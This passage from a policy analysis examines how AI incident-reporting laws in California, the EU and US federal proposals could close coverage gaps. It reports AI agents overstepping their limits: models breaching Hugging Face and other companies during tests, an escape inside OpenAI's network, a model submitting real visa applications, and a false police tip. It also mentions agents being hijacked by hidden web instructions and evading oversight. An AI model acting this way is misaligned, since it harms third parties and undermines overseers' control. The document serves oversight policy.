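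They should also decide in advance what would count against displacement. The strongest evidence would be that hacking-related work on downloaded models grew no faster than ordinary programming. If the rise began when a better open-weight model came out, and not when companies started preparing for the law, that would also suggest another cause. So would growth on downloaded models with no relative fall on the covered services, since new users would explain it better than existing users moving. If companies filed more reports while the fixed search found no more incidents, the law would have improved reporting without displacing anything.

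The most likely result may be little change in hacking-related work on the covered services, because the new duty adds so little to California's. The denominator of the displacement rate would then be close to zero, so the rate could take almost any value. Researchers should then report the change in each channel separately and say that the study can't estimate a rate.

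## How to close a coverage gap

Lawmakers can close a coverage gap before anyone has measured whether the gap shifts activity out of view. The Hugging Face breach was serious enough to deserve a report whether or not a law had pushed any activity into internal testing. But some activity will still fall outside a wider reporting duty, so it is worth asking how a developer could avoid each remedy.

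### Covering tests and internal use

The most direct remedy is to cover what happens before release. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, would require a report whenever someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, even if nobody is harmed. Under their proposal, loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary, because both are hard to prove.

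American agencies have already drafted a definition that could serve this purpose. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. They define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set, as quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. The Hugging Face breach would very probably qualify. So would an escape that stayed within OpenAI's own network, although the Commission interprets EU law as excluding such escapes.

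Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. A rule about cybersecurity breaches would probably not cover this event, but the control-incident definition fits it well.

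However, the definition lets the operator set the limits. A developer that lets its agents use any website will record fewer control incidents than a stricter developer running the same tests. A law could set a minimum limit, such as barring agents from other people's computers without the owner's permission. The definition also excludes actions that an "adversarial source" directed, such as a web page with hidden instructions that hijack an agent. This distinction between causes is sensible, but developers could also use it to classify an embarrassing event as an attack. That would matter less if they had to report events before arguing about the cause.

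A reporting duty should also apply when another company runs the test. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and a testing partner's configuration error led to breaches by Anthropic's models. If a law covered only tests developers run themselves, outsourced tests would become a new gap in coverage.

Developers might respond to a wider reporting duty by testing less, or by choosing easier tests if they have to report every one that goes wrong. A good definition of what to report removes part of this worry, since it would exclude cases where a model does what the testers asked, such as breaking into a dummy target inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid a report by skipping the assessment, and let companies anonymise and combine reports, so that finding a problem doesn't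 count against them. Someone in government would have to write the minimum requirements and update them as models change.

OpenAI's request to California concerns the same period before release. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that the company wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, especially for models that try to bypass internal controls. SB 53 already requires large developers to address the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use, so the request would mostly make an existing duty more explicit. Better monitoring would find more incidents, but developers would not have to report most of them unless California also changed its definition of a reportable incident.

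### Near misses and the volume of reports

GovAI would also make near misses reportable. The federal practices define a near miss as any event that stopped short of a control incident but made one foreseeable or imminent, and ask companies to report them voluntarily. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. If one containment failure in 50 harms somebody, a regulator that is told only about harm will receive one report for every 50 failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

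The duty to report should begin only after someone has reviewed an alert and found a real failure. If every automatic alert counted as a near miss, regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts would have produced 9.2 million reports, for only four breaches. Even with that limit, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

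The FDA created its hidden device reports partly to relieve overloaded reviewers. A better way to save their time would be to ask for a full report on each incident but only a quarterly table of near misses, grouped by cause, and to publish the table. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also favours combining mandatory and voluntary reports.

Grouping can hide a large pattern made of small events. The agents on the German wiki averaged fewer than five edits each, and no single edit would have alarmed anyone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found no mechanism in California's or the EU's rules for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. A law could fill this gap by requiring a full report once a group passes a set size, such as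 100 agents.

The cost depends on how long each report takes. At the two hours and $120 an hour used earlier for crash reports, 50 near-miss reports a year would cost $12,000. An AI failure is probably harder to reconstruct than a minor collision, and if each report took 20 hours, the annual cost would be $120,000. That would be a significant expense for a firm with five employees, though not for a company that spends billions on computing.

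### Compute, revenue and capability

Laws usually protect small firms with a threshold. California uses training compute to decide which developers are covered, and revenue to decide which of those have heavier duties. An advantage of both measures is that a company knows in advance which duties apply to it.

| Trigger | Advantage | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Has a clear date | Models in internal use, including those never released |
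| Training compute | Known early and hard to dispute | Smaller models with dangerous skills or powerful tools |
| Revenue | Spares small firms | Laboratories that sell little |
| Measured capability | Closest to the actual danger | Models nobody has tested |

The revenue threshold can bring back the release gap. In California, a laboratory that was funded by investors and did not release its very capable model would not have to submit quarterly risk summaries, even though its model might be exactly the kind they are meant to cover. Compute is a better threshold for this purpose, but it is only a rough indicator of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends combining it with other measures.

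Two federal bills would rely more on capability. Under Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would designate models capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of these models would have seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it and could add details later, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable events include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, the theft of its weights, and evidence that it can speed up the development of more powerful AI. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious events within 48 hours.

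The FRONTIER Act would also base duties on what a system can do. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest requirements. This lighter treatment addresses much of the worry about small businesses.

A capability trigger works only if someone measures the capability. The Commerce Department can't designate a model it doesn't know about, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If developers apply the criteria themselves, a developer can avoid the relevant test and then say it didn't know it was covered.

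A law that used both compute and capability to decide which models it covers would close most of the gap. Developers would have to run a standard set of tests on any model above a compute threshold, and the results would determine their remaining duties. If a developer skipped a test, the law would treat the model as having failed it. The regulator would also need the power to bring a smaller model under the law if it turned out to be dangerous. Few companies train models at California's threshold, so the compulsory tests would fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

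### Fixed reports and unannounced checks

Reports at fixed intervals cover models that are never released. Arnold and Llerena, drawing on METR's work, add that such reports remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. But a developer that knows the reporting date can temporarily improve its practices beforehand, as American counties could when they knew which days the air monitors would run. A quarterly report should therefore cover the whole quarter. For example, it could state the widest permissions any internal agent had during that period, instead of those in force on the last day.

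A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also rewards slow discovery. Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline counted from detection, even though it told the police more than two months after the tip. Requiring companies to search their logs every month would limit this delay.

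Unannounced checks are harder to prepare for, and a trial in Chile tested how much this matters. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, each September while it breeds. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2021) randomly varied how often inspectors visited street market sellers to enforce the ban and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. Sellers behave well in front of inspectors, so the researchers measured illegal sales by sending mystery shoppers to ask for hake.

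Some sellers adapted by hiding the fish, and others by passing it off as frozen hake from before the ban, which they could legally sell. Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones did. Frequent visits, meant to stop sellers from moving their sales to other days and markets, backfired because sellers who saw inspectors often learned more quickly how to evade them. An information campaign aimed at shoppers achieved about two thirds of the effect of the best inspection scheme. It was almost as cost-effective and easier to run, and the government chose to expand it.

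The finding on frequency is more useful for AI than the one on announced visits, because few people would expect announcing a visit to help. An auditor who asks for the same records every month teaches the developer's staff which records will be checked. Visiting less often, and asking different questions about different systems each time, might reveal more.

Unlike fish inspectors, who can't see what a stall sold yesterday, AI auditors can also review a randomly chosen past week if the developer keeps its transcripts. By then, the developer can no longer change what its models did. Random samples still miss rare events. In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 runs contained a breach. A random sample of 200 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 2,500 about a 10% chance. For rare events like these, searching every transcript for signs of internet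 access is a better use of time.

Surprise visits require trained staff and access to valuable secrets. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The milestones listed in the article do not specify what the auditor may see or whether it may arrive unannounced.

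### Missing records

An audit of past activity fails if the records are gone, and it is difficult to prove that someone deleted them on purpose. The US Acid Rain Program does not depend on such proof. Since the 1990s it has required power stations to give up one tradable allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Instruments in the chimney measure emissions continuously. If an instrument stops, the station still has to enter a figure for every missing hour, and the EPA's monitoring rules make that figure higher for stations whose instruments fail often.

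| Share of hours the instrument has worked | Concentration the station must enter for a long gap |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | The level that 90% of recent readings stayed below, or the average of the hours before and after the gap if that is higher |
| 90% to 95% | The same, but with the level that 95% of readings stayed below |
| 80% to 90% | The highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the station could produce |

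Stations in the top two rows fill short gaps with the average of the hours before and after. Suppose a station emits 10 tons an hour, its instrument is out for 100 hours, and it has to enter figures equivalent to 13 tons an hour. It must give up 1,300 allowances instead of 1,000. At $200 each, the extra 300 cost it $60,000, which gives it a good reason to repair the instrument quickly. Under the rules for local air monitors, by contrast, a county can benefit from a well-timed breakdown.

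A station that expects an exceptionally dirty day could still gain by switching off its instrument, because the substitute figure might be lower than the true one. But each shutdown lowers the share of hours the instrument has worked, which can raise the substitute figure for later gaps. The rule also penalizes stations for honest breakdowns. That is a little unfair, but it means the regulator doesn't have to find out why the instrument stopped.

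AI regulators could treat some missing transcripts in the same way. Suppose a developer used 100 units of computing, and its transcripts cover 80 of them and contain 40 cases of agents breaking their restrictions. At the same rate, the missing 20 units would add 10 cases, for a total of 50. If the developer had to use its worst monthly rate instead, say 1.2 cases per unit, they would add 24, for a total of 64.

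A typical rate can't stand in for an attack on another company, because such an event is too rare and serious. A better rule would make the loss of logs from a dangerous test reportable in itself. The developer would also need to know which logs to keep, and GovAI recommends that the law specify this. Storage costs money, and keeping customers' conversations raises privacy problems, so the strictest requirements should apply to internal runs with no customer data. A company might then move risky work into runs that the list of required records leaves out, so the regulator should be able to update the list.

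GovAI also wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, which would help when a victim has logs but can't tell whose agent visited. Someone running a downloaded model could probably remove the identifying information, so attribution would work better for internal tests and hosted services.

### Fines and the chance of detection

A company that cares only about money will comply with a duty if the expected fine exceeds what it saves by breaking the duty. If p is the chance of detection, F the fine and S the saving, this means

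p × F > S.

Suppose avoiding a report saves $100,000 and the largest fine is $1 million, as in California. If a court would impose the largest fine, the chance of detection must be above 10% (100,000/1,000,000) for the expected fine to exceed the savings.

| Saving from avoiding the duty | Fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1 million | More than 10% |
| $100,000 | $250,000 | More than 40% |
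| $1.5 million | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $1.5 million | $300 million | More than 0.5% |

If reporting an incident would cost a developer a $1.5 million contract, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it from hiding the incident, even if detection were certain. A company that hides an incident also risks its reputation. If discovery would cost it another $9 million in lost business, the total penalty in the first row would be $10 million, and a 1% chance of detection would be enough.

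Nobody knows how likely an unreported incident is to be detected under California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The chance of detection could easily be below 10% for an internal incident that no victim notices. A larger fine costs the state little to enact, but courts may be reluctant to impose an enormous penalty for a late report. Audits cost more but also provide information about what went wrong. Neither measure will deter a company from lawfully moving an activity outside the reporting duty, so the law first has to define that duty broadly enough.

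### Protection for early reports

Hoefer points out that a company's candid report of what failed and what its engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent a repeat. Suppose a report would add $2 million to a developer's expected legal costs. If the developer stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being discovered, in which case it would pay a $1 million fine and the same $2 million in legal costs. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × $3 million = $600,000, so silence is cheaper. If the law barred plaintiffs from using the report itself, and this reduced the cost of reporting to $300,000, reporting would be cheaper.

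Aviation has long encouraged reporting by limiting punishment. NASA, which can't punish pilots, collects their confidential safety reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. GovAI recommends testing legal protection for early AI reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests having developers pay a deposit that they get back gradually if they take part in good faith.

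Legal protection for companies that report incidents can leave victims to bear the losses. A law could limit this by protecting only the report, so that victims can still sue using other evidence, and by excluding late reports and deliberate misconduct. The protection should also cover only the facts a company discloses. Otherwise a company could file a vague early notice and claim protection for everything investigators later discovered.

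In November 2026 the White House task force urged agencies to relax their enforcement after cyberattacks, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes limits on liability for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. If Geller is right, the relief would make it easier for a victim such as Hugging Face to report an attack but would do little for a developer such as OpenAI.

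Companies also worry that reports will expose trade secrets or unrepaired security flaws. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that agencies must consider the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. These protections answer most of the objection, but complete secrecy is also dangerous, as the surgical stapler reports showed. A regulator could publish what failed and how the company fixed it, withhold the code, and delay details of a security flaw until the repair was ready. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict agencies from sharing internal-use assessments with other authorities, because a state agency may lack the expertise or power to act on the assessments.

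### The proposals as of December 2026

The White House process is the newest and least defined. In October the task force said that reporting incidents was a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no sanctions and no way to check compliance in the published account. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force then adopted its charter and put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing a disclosure process. On 12 November he described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

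| Proposal | Main change | What it leaves open | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's seven recommendations | Reports on near misses and internal incidents; independent investigations; agent attribution; required records; protection for early reports; checks that developers fix failures and share lessons | How legislatures would set the thresholds | Policy brief, September 2026 |
| Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law and AI | A lower bar for reports, regular reports on unreleased models, and investigative powers | Details, which agencies would set by regulation | Article, July 2026 |
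| Carnegie report on California | Guidance on which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports | Changes to the law itself, which the report expects to be needed | Published 10 November 2026 |
| OpenAI's request to California | Monitoring and security during training and testing | Which incidents developers must report | Public request, August 2026 |
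| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal reports within seven days, triggered by capability | Models the Commerce Department hasn't designated | Introduced in the House, June 2026 |
| White House disclosure process | A federal route for reporting breaches and other incidents | Sanctions and verification | In design, November 2026 |

The Carnegie report, which Ziosi co-wrote, is mostly about making the existing law work, while GovAI and the Institute for Law and AI want to change what it covers. Both are necessary, because better sorting of reports does nothing about incidents that nobody had to report, and a wider definition won't help if one official receives more reports than he can read. Of GovAI's recommendations, the duty to preserve records is probably the best place to start, because investigations, attribution and any later search for near misses all depend on it.

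Congress has been slow to act. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates Moran's bill to 25 June. In mid-September, Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that he hadn't yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors hoped for a hearing in November. One sponsor's office said that under the bill, the federal government would take over the area covered by the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

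A federal rule could also replace California's reports without a new act of Congress. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting standard as sufficient, and developers that follow it then need not report to the state. This would spare them from filing twice. But if the federal standard covered fewer incidents or had weaker enforcement, accepting it would add another gap to the several already in the law.
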